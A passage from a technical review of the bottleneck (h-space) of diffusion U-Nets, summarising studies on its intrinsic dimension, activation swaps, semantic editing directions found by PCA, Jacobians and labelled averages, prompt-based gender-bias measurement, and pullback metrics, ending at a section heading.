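Stable Diffusion's bottleneck has a lower spatial resolution than its input but contains more values. Shifts at the bottleneck change the meaning of pictures in both models, so compression cannot be the general explanation for this effect.

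Activations may vary in far fewer independent ways than the number of values in them suggests. Kvinge, Brown and Godfrey (2023), in *Exploring the Representation Manifolds of Stable Diffusion*, estimated their intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies. One of their two methods measures how fast the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If the points lie on a flat sheet, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours, so the dimension is 2 regardless of how many dimensions the surrounding space has.

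One study generated 5,000 pictures for each of four prompts and recorded the compressed code and the activations of an 8 by 8 layer just before the middle block at each of 50 steps. The code's estimated dimension fell steadily and ended between 55 and 85 out of a possible 16,384, depending on the prompt and the method, so low dimension is not unique to the bottleneck.

At the bottleneck, the estimate fell and then rose. The late rise probably does not reflect new picture content, because it persisted when Kvinge and colleagues froze the U-Net's input after step 40 so that only the timestep changed. They attribute the rise to the timestep encoding that the network adds to its features.

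The bottleneck did differ from the code in its response to unusual prompts. The test used ten prompts of the form "A cute pelican", including one with an invented animal. The lower the probability a separate language model assigned to a prompt, the higher the dimension at the bottleneck, while the code showed almost no such relation. This suggests that unfamiliar prompts produce more varied bottleneck activations, but ten prompts are few, and the paper advises caution.

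### Averaging out the noise

Each cell of the face model's bottleneck corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels, or 1,024 pixels. The average of 1,024 independent noise values has a standard deviation $\sqrt{1024}=32$ times smaller than that of a single value. In the noisy image at $t=750$, the picture has a weight of about 0.06 and the noise has a weight of nearly 1. In a patch with an average brightness of 0.5, the picture contributes about 0.03 to each pixel, much less than the noise does. Averaging over the patch leaves the picture's contribution at 0.03 but reduces the noise to about 0.03 as well. A feature that covers several patches, such as dark hair, should stand out clearly, whereas an eyelash averages out along with the noise.

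This could explain how the network detects hair colour or pose in an image that looks like static. The effect is weaker in Stable Diffusion, where a bottleneck cell corresponds to only 64 positions of the code, so plain averaging would reduce the noise by a factor of 8.

A trained network does not have to use plain averages. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis*, give a more general formula. If a convolution that shrinks the grid has weights $\lambda_{ij}$, it multiplies the standard deviation of independent noise by

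$$\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_{ij}^2}$$

For plain averaging over 1,024 pixels, each weight is 1/1024 and the formula gives 1/32, as before. In SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion that shrinks its grid only twice, the measured average values for the two shrinking layers are 0.2036 and 0.1509.

The formula covers only one kernel acting on one grid, so these values don't show that a whole layer strongly reduces noise. A real layer adds up the results of hundreds of kernels, one for each input channel, which increases the noise again. The formula also leaves out the kernel's effect on the picture. A kernel that multiplies each pixel by 0.2 has a value of 0.2, but it weakens the picture and the noise equally. Lim and colleagues say that their result "does not directly prove semantic concentration" and use it only to explain why the bottleneck is a stable place to intervene. They also derive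 a similar formula for self-attention, which averages over positions too, so the argument is not specific to U-Nets.

Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli (2025), in *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser*, looked for the place where a trained U-Net removes noise. They averaged each channel over the grid, which gives one number $a_i$ for each of the $d$ channels in a layer, and computed

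$$\frac{\left(\sum_i |a_i|\right)^2}{d\,\sum_i a_i^2}$$

This ratio is 1 if all channels are equally active and $1/d$ if only one is active. It rose within the blocks of the shrinking half, then fell in the middle block and the expanding half. They infer that the shrinking half sorts picture and noise into different channels, and that the network starts to switch off the noisy channels in the middle block. If so, the bottleneck is the first place with a fairly clean description of the picture. Its channel averages were also the most stable of any block. More noise mainly made them larger and barely changed their direction.

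To find out what these 512 averages describe, Kadkhodaie and colleagues generated new pictures from them. At each step, they adjusted the noisy image until its averages matched those of a target photograph of 64 by 64 pixels, then removed some noise. The eight pictures they made for each target shared its overall layout and textures but were not copies. When they grouped photographs by their averages, the photographs within each group looked alike, but the groups only partly matched object categories. The bottleneck in this model therefore represents general appearance more than object category.

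### Swapping the bottleneck between two faces

If the skip connections carry detail and the bottleneck carries the gist, then swapping only the bottleneck activations of two pictures should swap only the gist. Haas and colleagues tested this on two samples from the face model. They swapped the samples' bottleneck activations at every step, but kept each sample's starting noise and the fresh noise added at each step. High-level traits such as gender moved to the other picture, while the backgrounds stayed.

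Jeong, Kwon and Uh did something similar with real photographs in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*. They inverted two photographs to noise, then used Asyrp's update to regenerate the first with its bottleneck activations replaced by those of the second. The result showed the person from the second photograph with the colours and background of the first, but it was badly distorted. Adding the second photograph's activations to those of the first, instead of replacing them, caused much less distortion.

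They attribute the distortion to a lost correlation between the length of the bottleneck activation and the lengths of the skip features. Sun and colleagues later relied on this finding. The correlation within one picture is roughly 0.3 or more throughout generation and is strong near $T$. It is around zero between the bottleneck of one picture and the skip features of another, so a swap gives the expanding half combinations that were rare in training.

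Their remedy is to rescale the second activation $b$ to the length of the first, $a$, and then rotate from $a$ towards $b$. If $\theta$ is the angle between them and $\gamma$ is the share of the second picture, the new activation is

$$\frac{\sin((1-\gamma)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,a+\frac{\sin(\gamma\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,b$$

Rotating halfway between two perpendicular vectors of length 1 gives a vector of length 1, whereas averaging them gives one of length 0.71. In a test on 5,000 pairs of faces, the FID was 32.1 for rotation, 36.9 for straight-line blending and 49.9 for addition. Raising $\gamma$ above 0.6 lowered the quality without making the face more like the second person's. Jeong and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.3$.

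They then asked 50 people which photograph each trait of the blended face came from. The table shows how often people chose the second photograph, which supplied the bottleneck activations.

| Trait | From the second photograph |
|---|---|
| Glasses | 94% |
| Jaw line | 75% |
| Nose | 72% |
| Expression | 63% |
| Eyes | 56% |
| Make-up | 9% |
| Skin colour | 6% |
| Hair colour | 4% |

Shape tends to pass through the bottleneck, while colour tends to go around it. The full method probably sharpens this split, because it also corrects $x_t$ to restore elements of the first photograph, such as make-up and hair colour. But the correction does not create the split, since plain replacement also left the first photograph's colours in place.

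What counts as gist also depends on the training pictures. The second picture determined the rough shape of the building in a model trained on churches, and the layout of the room, including the position of the bed, in a model trained on bedrooms. Neither a bedroom's layout nor hair colour is really a fine detail, so "gist" and "detail" describe the division only loosely.

### A different result in Stable Diffusion

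Jeong and colleagues saw a similar but less clear effect in a pilot test on Stable Diffusion. In *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in Stable Diffusion 2. They started two generations from the same noise with different prompts. During the second, they replaced either the bottleneck activations or a group of skip connections with those from the first.

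Replacing the bottleneck activations had "an almost imperceptible effect" on the picture, but replacing the skip connections one level up, on the 16 by 16 grid, transferred most of the spatial structure. In one example, a picture of a zebra kept its stripes and colours but took on the outline of an elephant and the savannah behind it. Skip connections therefore carry much more than fine detail in this model.

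The prompt may explain part of the contrast with the face model, which has none. During the swap, the second prompt still reached the expanding half of the U-Net through cross-attention, so the word "zebra" could affect the image without passing through the bottleneck or the skip connections. Schaerf and colleagues did not test a swap with the prompt removed from the later layers, so their result does not separate the prompt's influence from that of the skip connections.

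Other interventions confirm that Stable Diffusion models can lose much of their bottleneck with little harm. *BK-SDM* (2023) reports that deleting the middle stage of Stable Diffusion 1.4, without retraining, raised the FID only from 13.05 to 15.60. In SDXL, Lim and colleagues scaled down a random half of the bottleneck activations during the early steps. The images kept their meaning, and the FID rose from 18.86 to 20.59.

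Yet Li, Shen and colleagues showed that a learned shift at the bottleneck can change the gender of the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures. The two findings are compatible, because an optimiser can find a shift that strongly affects the later layers even if the model does not normally convey gender through its bottleneck.

The role of the skip connections also changes during generation. When Lim and colleagues amplified them in the last 60% of the steps, edges became sharper, as expected if they carry detail. Amplifying them earlier, before there is any fine detail to carry, mostly changed what the picture showed.

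### Decoding the bottleneck

Another way to find out what the bottleneck contains is to turn its activations back into a picture without the rest of the U-Net. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Potential of the Semantic Latent Space in Diffusion Models*, did this for photographs with and without haze. They first considered replacing the activations of a clear photograph with those of its hazy version, but the output barely changed because the skip connections still carried the clear photograph.

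Instead, they added noise to clear photographs up to timestep $t$, passed them through a frozen ImageNet model and recorded $h_t$. For each timestep, they trained a small decoder to rebuild the noise-free photograph from $h_t$ alone. They then gave these decoders the activations of hazy photographs, which they had not used in training. At small $t$, the decoded pictures showed the scene, much like those from the clear versions, but at larger $t$ they showed mostly haze and almost none of the scene.

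Yang and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck shifts from encoding content to encoding haze as $t$ grows. They link this shift to the coarse-to-fine order of generation, since haze is a coarse property of the whole picture. But the decoders could still recover the content of clear photographs at the same timesteps, so the bottleneck does not stop encoding content for all images. Haze lowers contrast, so noise may hide a hazy scene at a smaller $t$ than a clear one. The pale cast over the whole picture would survive, because averaging over large patches preserves it. Dark photographs, which also have low contrast, gave the same pattern.

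Either way, the bottleneck holds enough information to reconstruct a recognisable scene without skip features. This does not show how much the U-Net itself relies on the bottleneck for this content, because the decoder is a separate network trained to extract whatever it can.

### Matching the bottleneck by changing the noisy image

*Diffusion Mental Averages* (Thawatdamrongkit, Seripanitkarn and Suwajanakorn, 2026) aims to produce a single sharp picture of a model's typical dog or astronaut. Averaging the pixels of many samples gives a blur, so the paper averages bottleneck activations instead. Simply replacing $h_t$ with the average gave inconsistent pictures, because each sample's skip connections still carried information specific to that sample.

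Their solution leaves the bottleneck alone and changes its input. They begin with 1,000 different starting noises and one prompt, and repeat three operations at each step:

1. Run the U-Net on all 1,000 noisy codes and compute the average of their bottleneck activations, $\bar h_t$.
2. Adjust each noisy code $x_t$ for 300 small optimisation steps to reduce $\lVert h_t(x_t)-\bar h_t\rVert^2$, the squared distance between its own activation and the average.
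3. Take an ordinary DDIM step from each adjusted code.

After 10 of the 20 generation steps, the adjustments stop and the sampler completes the rest. By then the samples have converged so far that each one produces nearly the same picture. The average LPIPS distance between ten such pictures was 0.129, against 0.572 and 0.643 for two other methods that produce realistic prototypes. For "freedom", the method consistently produced the Statue of Liberty. The method is slow, taking about ten hours on one graphics card.

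This experiment used a variant of Stable Diffusion, the family in which Schaerf and colleagues found that swapping the bottleneck did almost nothing. The results differ because a swap leaves the skip connections carrying a picture that contradicts the new bottleneck activations. Here, the U-Net computes both from the adjusted code, so they agree. The bottleneck can therefore summarize the noisy code well even in a model where overwriting the bottleneck has little effect. Kadkhodaie and colleagues reconstructed pictures in the same way, by changing the noisy image until its summary matched.

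The summary is still incomplete. When Thawatdamrongkit and colleagues used CLIP to divide their samples into groups and averaged each group separately, the average often lost what distinguished the group. To preserve it, they first had to adapt the model to each group with a learned word or a small set of extra weights. They suggest that this adaptation supplies properties that h-space misses, such as colour and layout. Colour also mostly bypassed the bottleneck in the face experiments of Jeong and colleagues.

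### Why h-space is an incomplete code

Unlike a GAN's latent vector, a sequence of bottleneck activations does not determine the image. In the swap experiment by Haas and colleagues, the same sequence produced different images from different starting noise, because the rest of the information reached the output through the skip connections.

The activations also do not persist from one step to the next. The U-Net computes $h_t$ from $x_t$ at each step, so a single edit to $h_t$ affects later steps only through the change it makes to $x_{t-1}$. This is why Asyrp repeats its shift over hundreds of timesteps.

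For the same reason, one cannot choose the activations $h_T,\dots,h_1$ independently, unlike the entries of a GAN's random vector. When Jeong and colleagues replaced the first activation, they changed the course of the original photograph's generation, so the U-Net's later activations differed from those it had computed for the unedited photograph. With DDIM, the starting noise $x_T$ and the prompt, if there is one, determine every activation in an unedited run. The sequence therefore adds no information about the picture to what $x_T$ and the prompt already contain, but some of that information is easier to read and edit in the activations.

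## Finding semantic directions from samples and labels

Asyrp requires a text description of an attribute before training can produce a shift for it. Haas and colleagues looked for directions without CLIP guidance and without retraining the generator. They tried the directions in which bottleneck activations vary most across many faces, the directions that most affect one face, and the average difference between faces with and without an attribute. Their main experiments use the celebrity-face model with the 8 by 8 bottleneck.

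### Principal components of the activations

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a cloud of points is most spread out. For activations $h^{(1)},\dots,h^{(n)}$ with mean $\bar h$, the leading component is the vector $w$ of length 1 that maximises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(w\cdot(h^{(i)}-\bar h)\big)^2$$

Each further component maximises the same quantity among the directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

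Haas and colleagues generated random faces, saved $h_t$ at every timestep and ran PCA separately for each timestep, treating the whole grid as one vector of 32,768 numbers. An editing direction consists of the component of the same rank from each timestep, such as the leading one. These components may not match, because PCA leaves the sign of a component open and two components with similar variance can swap ranks from one timestep to the next. Even so, several of the directions had a clear effect, such as turning the head or changing the person's gender, age or smile.

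Haas and colleagues compared the two leading components with random directions scaled to the same length, which barely changed the image. Outperforming random directions is easy, because a random vector in 32,768 dimensions typically has a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{32768}\approx0.006$ with any given direction, so hardly any of its length lies along the few directions in which faces vary most.

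It is more telling that the components correspond to nameable attributes at all, because PCA uses neither labels nor the images themselves. Haas and colleagues write that many components have a clear meaning, but they named the components by eye and don't say how many were clear.

Most of these directions change the whole face. The only local change found was the smile, and no direction closed the eyes. PCA would probably miss that change if nearly all the generated faces have open eyes, because a rare difference adds little to the total variance.

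### Directions that change one image most

To find more local edits, Haas and colleagues asked which small changes to $h_t$ would alter a given image most. The answer comes from the Jacobian of the noise estimate,

$$J_t=\frac{\partial\epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)}{\partial h_t}$$

with $x_t$, and therefore the skip features, held fixed. Its top right singular vectors are the bottleneck directions with the strongest effect on the noise estimate. They also have the strongest effect on the predicted clean image $P_t$, because with $x_t$ fixed, a change in the noise estimate changes $P_t$ by a constant multiple.

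To find the top $k$ singular vectors, they run power iteration on several vectors at once:

1. Draw $k$ random vectors of 32,768 numbers each, then make them perpendicular to one another and of length 1.
2. For each vector $v$, compute $u=J_tv$, the rate at which the noise estimate changes as $h_t$ starts to move along $v$. Software can compute this derivative in a single forward pass, by tracking the rate of change of every value alongside the value itself.
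3. Hold $u$ fixed and compute the gradient of the single number $u\cdot\epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)$ with respect to $h_t$. This is ordinary backpropagation, and the result equals $J_t^{\mathsf T}u=J_t^{\mathsf T}J_tv$.
4. Make the $k$ new vectors perpendicular and of length 1 again, and return to step 2 until they stop changing.

This takes longer when the singular values are close together. If the two largest are 2.0 and 1.8, each round multiplies the ratio of a vector's component along the weaker direction to its component along the stronger one by $0.9^2=0.81$. If the two components start equal, the ratio takes 22 rounds to fall below 1%. Without step 4, all $k$ vectors would drift towards the strongest direction.

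The resulting directions open and close the eyes, raise the eyebrows or move the mouth. Haas and colleagues computed each direction from one face at one timestep, but it worked when they applied it at all timesteps, and it had a similar effect on other faces. The calculation uses no other faces, so it doesn't favour directions that transfer to them. The transfer is therefore better evidence for a shared structure than a shift that $f_t$ learned from a thousand images, although the evidence again comes from selected pictures.

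### Restricting the edit to a region

Someone who wants to change only the mouth can multiply the noise estimate by a mask $M$, which is 1 inside a chosen region and 0 elsewhere, before taking the Jacobian:

$$J_t^{\text{masked}}=\frac{\partial\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)\odot M\big)}{\partial h_t}$$

Here $\odot$ is entrywise multiplication. The top singular vectors now have the strongest effect inside the region, but the calculation doesn't measure their effect outside it. A direction that opens the mouth may therefore also change the hair.

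*Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* (Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues, 2024) measured this leakage on 5,000 celebrity photographs. It divided the change outside the region by the change inside it, so lower values are better. The values exceed 1 partly because the area outside the region is much larger.

| Edit | No mask | Mask | Mask, with shared directions removed |
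|---|---|---|---|
| Closed eyes | 5.18 | 3.66 | 2.87 |
| Smile | 4.30 | 3.62 | 2.73 |
| Red lips | 6.61 | 4.32 | 3.26 |
| Gaze | 4.05 | 3.53 | 3.07 |

The last column is for their own method. It computes a Jacobian for each region and splits it into a joint part, whose directions all regions share, and an individual part perpendicular to the joint one. They kept 30 joint directions and five individual ones per region. Moving along the joint directions changed the whole picture, including the person's gender in one case. They took all the directions for the last two columns from a single photograph, which tests transfer between faces on a much larger scale than Haas and colleagues' examples did.

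In *Unsupervised Region-Based Image Editing of Denoising Diffusion Models*, Li, Song and colleagues (2024) take the Jacobian for the masked region and subtract its projection onto the Jacobian for the rest of the image. When they edited smiles on 500 faces, identity similarity to the original faces was 0.86, against 0.72 for their reproduction of the method of Haas and colleagues. The comparison did not equalise how much the people smiled, and a fainter smile would also preserve identity better.

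The method of Li, Song and colleagues found no meaningful directions for very small masks, such as one covering a single tooth. These details may be too fine for the 8 by 8 grid.

### Averaging labelled examples

PCA and the Jacobian produce directions that someone then has to name. If labels are available, the search can start from the attribute instead. Take $n$ pairs of images, where $q_i^+$ is the latent representation of an image with the attribute and $q_i^-$ that of an image without it. The direction is the mean difference:

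$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i^+-q_i^-)$$

The difference between the bottleneck activations for one smiling and one unsmiling person also reflects their differences in hair, pose and lighting. Averaging over $n$ such pairs preserves the smile component, while unrelated differences shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt n$.

The representation $q$ can be the sequence of bottleneck activations or the starting noise $x_T$. Finding a smile direction took more than 200 labelled examples in $x_T$, compared with a few at the bottleneck. If "a few" means five, the smile is about $\sqrt{200/5}\approx6$ times stronger relative to unrelated differences at the bottleneck than in $x_T$.

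Haas and colleagues labelled generated faces with a classifier for 40 facial attributes and a separate network for head pose. For each attribute, they used the highest- and lowest-scoring faces as positive and negative examples. The directions could be added together, and one demonstration combines changes of expression, pose, age and glasses.

They also extracted directions for facial expressions from real photographs of 100 people, who each showed a neutral face and several emotions. They inverted the photographs with DDIM, recorded the bottleneck activations during inversion, and subtracted the average activations for neutral faces from those for the most intense expressions. Because the same people appear in both groups, their identities cancel in the subtraction. The resulting directions also worked on generated faces.

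The classifier-based directions lack this safeguard. If people with glasses tend to be older in the samples, averaging over more pairs does not remove the age difference, because it occurs consistently. The direction for glasses then also makes people look older.

### Projecting out unwanted attributes

The remedy comes from GANs. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, found that directions for gender, age and glasses were highly correlated. They added glasses without changing age or gender by removing the overlap between the directions. To remove $v_2$ from $v_1$, subtract the part of $v_1$ that lies along $v_2$:

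$$v_{1\perp2}=v_1-\frac{v_1\cdot v_2}{\lVert v_2\rVert^2}\,v_2$$

For example, let the direction for glasses be $v_1=(3,1)$ and the direction for age $v_2=(1,1)$. Their dot product is 4 and the squared length of $v_2$ is 2, so the formula subtracts $2\times(1,1)$ and leaves $(1,-1)$. This is perpendicular to $(1,1)$, as intended. To remove several directions at once, Haas and colleagues put them in the columns of a matrix $V$ and compute

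$$v=\big[I-V(V^{\mathsf T}V)^{-1}V^{\mathsf T}\big]v_0$$

where $v_0$ is the original direction and $I$ the identity matrix. Subtracting the directions one after another would not do, because removing the second could bring back some of the first.

They tested this on five attributes. For each, they edited 100 random faces and used CLIP to measure the change in all five attribute scores, then repeated the experiment ten times with new faces. The table gives the average change before and after projection. The standard deviations over the repeats were mostly between 0.01 and 0.04.

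| Edit | Smile score | Glasses score | Age score | Gender score | Hat score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 → 0.24 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.08 → 0.04 | 0.31 → 0.09 | 0.07 → 0.03 |
| Glasses | 0.48 → 0.22 | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.68 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.07 | 0.14 → 0.36 |
| Age | 0.07 → 0.02 | 0.40 → 0.38 | 0.74 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.16 | 0.18 → 0.04 |
| Gender | 0.40 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.08 | 0.66 → 0.39 | 0.09 → 0.07 |
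| Hat | 0.42 → 0.13 | 0.39 → 0.03 | 0.37 → 0.02 | 0.66 → 0.02 | 0.41 → 0.44 |

Before projection, the smile edit changed the gender score more than the smile score, and the glasses edit changed the age, gender and smile scores more than the glasses score. After projection, each edit had its largest effect on its own attribute. The edits became more specific and not merely weaker, since the average effect on the other attributes fell from 0.36 to 0.12, while the average effect on the intended one fell only from 0.48 to 0.41.

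Some entanglement remained. The age edit changed the glasses score almost as much as before. The glasses edit's effect on the hat score was the only one of the 20 unintended effects that grew, rising from 0.14 to 0.36, nearly as large as the edit's effect on the glasses score.

A change of 0.3 may not mean the same thing for every score in a row, because CLIP scored age and gender by choosing between opposites such as "A man" and "A woman", but scored a smile by comparing "A smiling person" with "A person". Four edits also changed the gender score by exactly 0.66, which suggests a ceiling, perhaps because they pushed nearly all the faces to the same gender. Comparing one score before and after projection is safer than comparing different scores within a row.

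### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

An edit can still change someone's apparent age after projection, because the change depends on how the rest of the network responds to the edit. In the example above, suppose the first number alone determines how old a face looks, and the second determines whether the person wears a formal collar. If older people in the samples wear such collars more often, the mean difference for age is $(1,1)$, even though the collar doesn't affect how old the face looks. Projection turns the glasses direction into $(1,-1)$, which still raises the first number and makes the face look older, and also removes the collar. To leave apparent age unchanged, the edit would have to be perpendicular to $(1,0)$, the direction apparent age responds to.

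But a mean difference also includes any other features that tend to occur with the attribute. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses an inner product adjusted for such correlations to compare concept vectors in language models, whereas Haas and colleagues use the ordinary inner product.

Something similar may explain the hats, since a vector perpendicular to the mean difference for hats can still add a hat. If the original glasses direction contained parts with opposite effects on the hat score, they would have partly cancelled, and removing one would expose the other's effect.

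Perpendicular directions do not imply statistical independence either. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) considers points spread evenly over a unit sphere. Their coordinates lie along perpendicular axes but depend on each other, because when one is close to 1, all the others must be close to 0.

It is also unremarkable for two concept vectors to be nearly perpendicular. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. The drop in CLIP scores is therefore the main evidence that projection helps, and the angle between the vectors adds little.

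### Churches, bedrooms and other datasets

Haas and colleagues repeated the unsupervised searches on models trained on churches and bedrooms. Both PCA and the Jacobian produced directions that changed the pictures, but the changes were harder to interpret than those for faces. They attribute this to the less regular data. A church tower can appear almost anywhere in a picture, but the face photographs are aligned, so a mouth nearly always falls in the same cells of the bottleneck grid, and one fixed pattern over the grid can represent "open mouth".

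However, Kouzelis and colleagues did find meaningful directions for churches. They marked the windows or the ground in one picture, then found directions that alter those regions. Marking a region supplies some of the regularity the dataset lacks, but it also means a person has chosen what to look for.

A later method by Zhang and colleagues trains a set of shifts so that a second network can tell them apart, and it allows a rough count of interpretable directions. Sixteen people with a background in computer vision judged the directions, with two people judging each one. A direction passed only if the picture changed smoothly over nine strengths of the shift, the change was the same in eight examples, and the change was easy to interpret.

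| Model | Directions trained | Identified by the network | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 32 | 77% | 52% |
| Anime faces | 128 | 85% | 36% |
| Dogs | 256 | 87% | 31% |
| Celebrity faces | 256 | 93% | 28% |

On celebrity faces, almost every direction had an effect distinct enough for the network to identify, but people found fewer than a third interpretable. Zhang and colleagues deliberately trained more directions than the number of separate attributes they expected to find, so many directions combine several attributes, such as the thickness and width of a digit. The percentages still correspond to about 72 interpretable directions for celebrity faces and 79 for dogs, all found without labels.

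### Reading biases with prompts

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt can take the place of the label. Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024), in *Decoding Diffusion*, introduced the comparison of neutral, male and female prompts that they later extended in *SCALEX*. They had ChatGPT write ten descriptions for each of ten professions, such as a pilot inspecting an aircraft, and recorded the bottleneck activations $h_0$ for the neutral wording, $h_f$ for the female and $h_m$ for the male one. Using the same starting noise for all three removes much of the variation that has nothing to do with the prompt. With $d$ as the cosine distance, they computed

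$$\Delta=d(h_f,h_0)-d(h_m,h_0)$$

A positive value means that the neutral activation is closer to the male one. Professions with a larger $\Delta$ tended to have fewer women in their pictures. The rank correlation, calculated from the published figures, is about −0.83 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.78 for SDXL, where −1 means exactly opposite orders. Chefs fit the pattern poorly in SDXL too. Their $\Delta$ is nearly the same as that of scientists (0.0185 and 0.0172), but only 3% of the chefs were women, compared with 33% of the scientists.

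The result depends somewhat on the wording. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Zeng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the values of $\Delta$ for "female/male" and for "woman/man", but only 0.72 when they used "Ms." and "Mr." instead. In SDXL, the correlation for these titles was 0.50. A name or title can also suggest an age or a region, so the comparison may measure more than gender.

The same approach can rank descriptions that never mention gender. Among prompts about hair, a bald head with a groomed beard was closest to "a man", and shoulder-length hair with soft curls was closest to "a woman". To test whether such differences affect the image, Zeng and colleagues took the activation for a portrait of a woman, subtracted the activation for a portrait of a man, and added the result at the bottleneck. With this change, images of a king, a farmer and a scientist became images of women.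 They extracted these directions from the model with the small set of weights added for faster generation, but in their examples the directions also worked in the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5.

These measurements do not show where a bias arises. The prompt reaches the bottleneck through cross-attention, so an association between "pilot" and "man" in the text model could produce the same distances even if the U-Net added no bias of its own. Zeng and colleagues' map of 24,700 food captions has the same limitation. Dishes on square plates and dishes on rectangular plates formed separate clusters, from which they infer that plate shape is an important feature for the generator, but captions that share the word "square" may already be close together in the text model.

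## Measuring noisy images by their effect on the bottleneck

Most of the edits described so far changed the bottleneck activations directly. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) instead changed the noisy image $x_t$ and used the bottleneck to choose the change. The method needed such a guide because ordinary distance between noisy images depends little on what they show. At $t=750$, two versions of one photograph with different noise are almost as far apart as noisy versions of two different photographs, because nearly all of the difference is noise. If bottleneck activations follow the content more closely, one can measure a change to $x_t$ by how much it changes $h_t$.

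### Taking lengths from the bottleneck

The tangent space at a point is the set of directions in which one can take a small step from it. For a point on a globe, it is the flat plane that touches the globe there. Each of the 196,608 numbers in the face model's noisy image can change freely, so the tangent space at any such image contains every array of that size. A metric assigns a length to each small step, and that length can depend on where the step starts.

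A pullback metric takes its lengths from another space. Let $f$ be the part of the U-Net that computes $h_t$ from $x_t$ at one timestep, and let $J$ be its Jacobian at a given noisy image. A small step $v$ changes $h_t$ by about $Jv$, so Park and colleagues define the squared length of the step as

$$\lVert v\rVert_{\text{pb}}^2=\lVert Jv\rVert^2=v^{\mathsf T}J^{\mathsf T}J\,v$$

Suppose an image has two pixels and the bottleneck holds only their sum, $h=x_1+x_2$. The Jacobian is the row $(1,1)$. A step of ordinary length 1 along $(1,1)$ adds about 0.707 to each pixel and therefore about 1.41 to $h$, so its pullback length is $\sqrt2$. A step of the same size along $(1,-1)$ adds about 0.707 to one pixel and subtracts the same amount from the other, so $h$ doesn't change and the pullback length is 0.

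In this example, the lengths are the same everywhere because the function is linear. With $h=x_1^2$, the slope is $2x_1$, so a step of 0.01 in $x_1$ has a length of about 0.02 at $x_1=1$ and 0.06 at $x_1=3$. The U-Net is also nonlinear, so $J$, and therefore the length of a given step, depends on the noisy image. The length of a longer path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps. A geodesic is a path that no small detour can shorten.

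Park and colleagues looked for changes to $x_t$ that most affect $h_t$. Haas and colleagues also used a Jacobian, but for the other half of the network, to look for changes to $h_t$ that most affect the noise estimate. A change to $x_t$ also alters the features in the skip connections, which helps determine the final picture, but the pullback metric does not measure this effect.

### Fifty directions for each image

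The steps with the greatest pullback length are the top right singular vectors of $J$, written $v_1,v_2,\dots$ in decreasing order of their singular values $\sigma_i$. Each $v_i$ has a matching direction $u_i$ in h-space, with $Jv_i=\sigma_iu_i$.

Park and colleagues computed the top 50 pairs for each noisy image by power iteration. They call $v_1,\dots,v_{50}$ a local latent basis, "local" because the basis differs between images and timesteps. They use "tangent space" more narrowly than usual, to mean only the combinations of $u_1,\dots,u_{50}$. Finding all 50 pairs took three to four minutes on one graphics card, and finding three took about ten seconds.

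To test whether these directions are special, Park and colleagues also moved noisy images along random directions, which badly degraded the pictures. They then projected a random vector onto the 50 directions, which gave a random combination of them. Moving along this combination changed features such as the pose without distorting the picture. This is stronger evidence than a gallery of the best single directions, because nobody selected the combination for its effect. However, they show only a few examples.

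### One edit at one timestep

The simplest edit adds a multiple of $v$ to $x_t$, but this sometimes produced noisy pictures. Park and colleagues therefore used a method they call x-space guidance:

$$\tilde x_t=x_t+\gamma\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t+v)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the noise estimate when $v$ is added to the input, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Near $T$, this is almost the same as adding $\gamma v$, because the input is nearly all noise and a good noise estimate nearly copies it, including any small change. An earlier version of the work, *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), approximated the Jacobian of the noise estimate near $T$ as 0.99 times the identity matrix. At $0.6T$, guidance and simple addition differ more. Guidance preserved the original picture better, but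 Park and colleagues write that they do not know why.

A complete edit of a photograph has five steps:

1. Invert the photograph to its starting noise $x_T$ with DDIM.
2. Run generation down to the chosen timestep $t$.
3. Compute the local basis at $x_t$.
4. Shift $x_t$ by x-space guidance along one of the basis vectors.
5. Finish the generation as usual.

Asyrp repeats its shift over hundreds of timesteps, but here a change at one timestep is enough because the sampler passes the altered $x_t$ on to the next step. The change can be very small. For models without prompts, Park and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.5 at $T$, 1 at $0.8T$ and 4 at $0.6T$. For images of 256 by 256 pixels, the starting noise has length about $\sqrt{196{,}608}\approx443$, so a single editing step at $T$ moves it by about 0.1% of its length.

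They edited faces, animals, flowers and other subjects. Edits at $T$ changed coarse attributes such as age or species, while edits at $0.6T$ changed finer ones such as the colour of a nose or a facial expression. They labelled the attributes after seeing the results, and they show example pictures of the edits but report no scores.

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the basis also depends on the prompt, which reaches the bottleneck through cross-attention. Park and colleagues used a prompt to compute the basis but not to generate the picture. With the prompt "lion", each of the top three directions made the animal more like a lion. The top five directions for "zebra" also had similar effects to one another, while those for "chimpanzee" had different effects but all added chimpanzee-like features.

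### Moving a direction to another image

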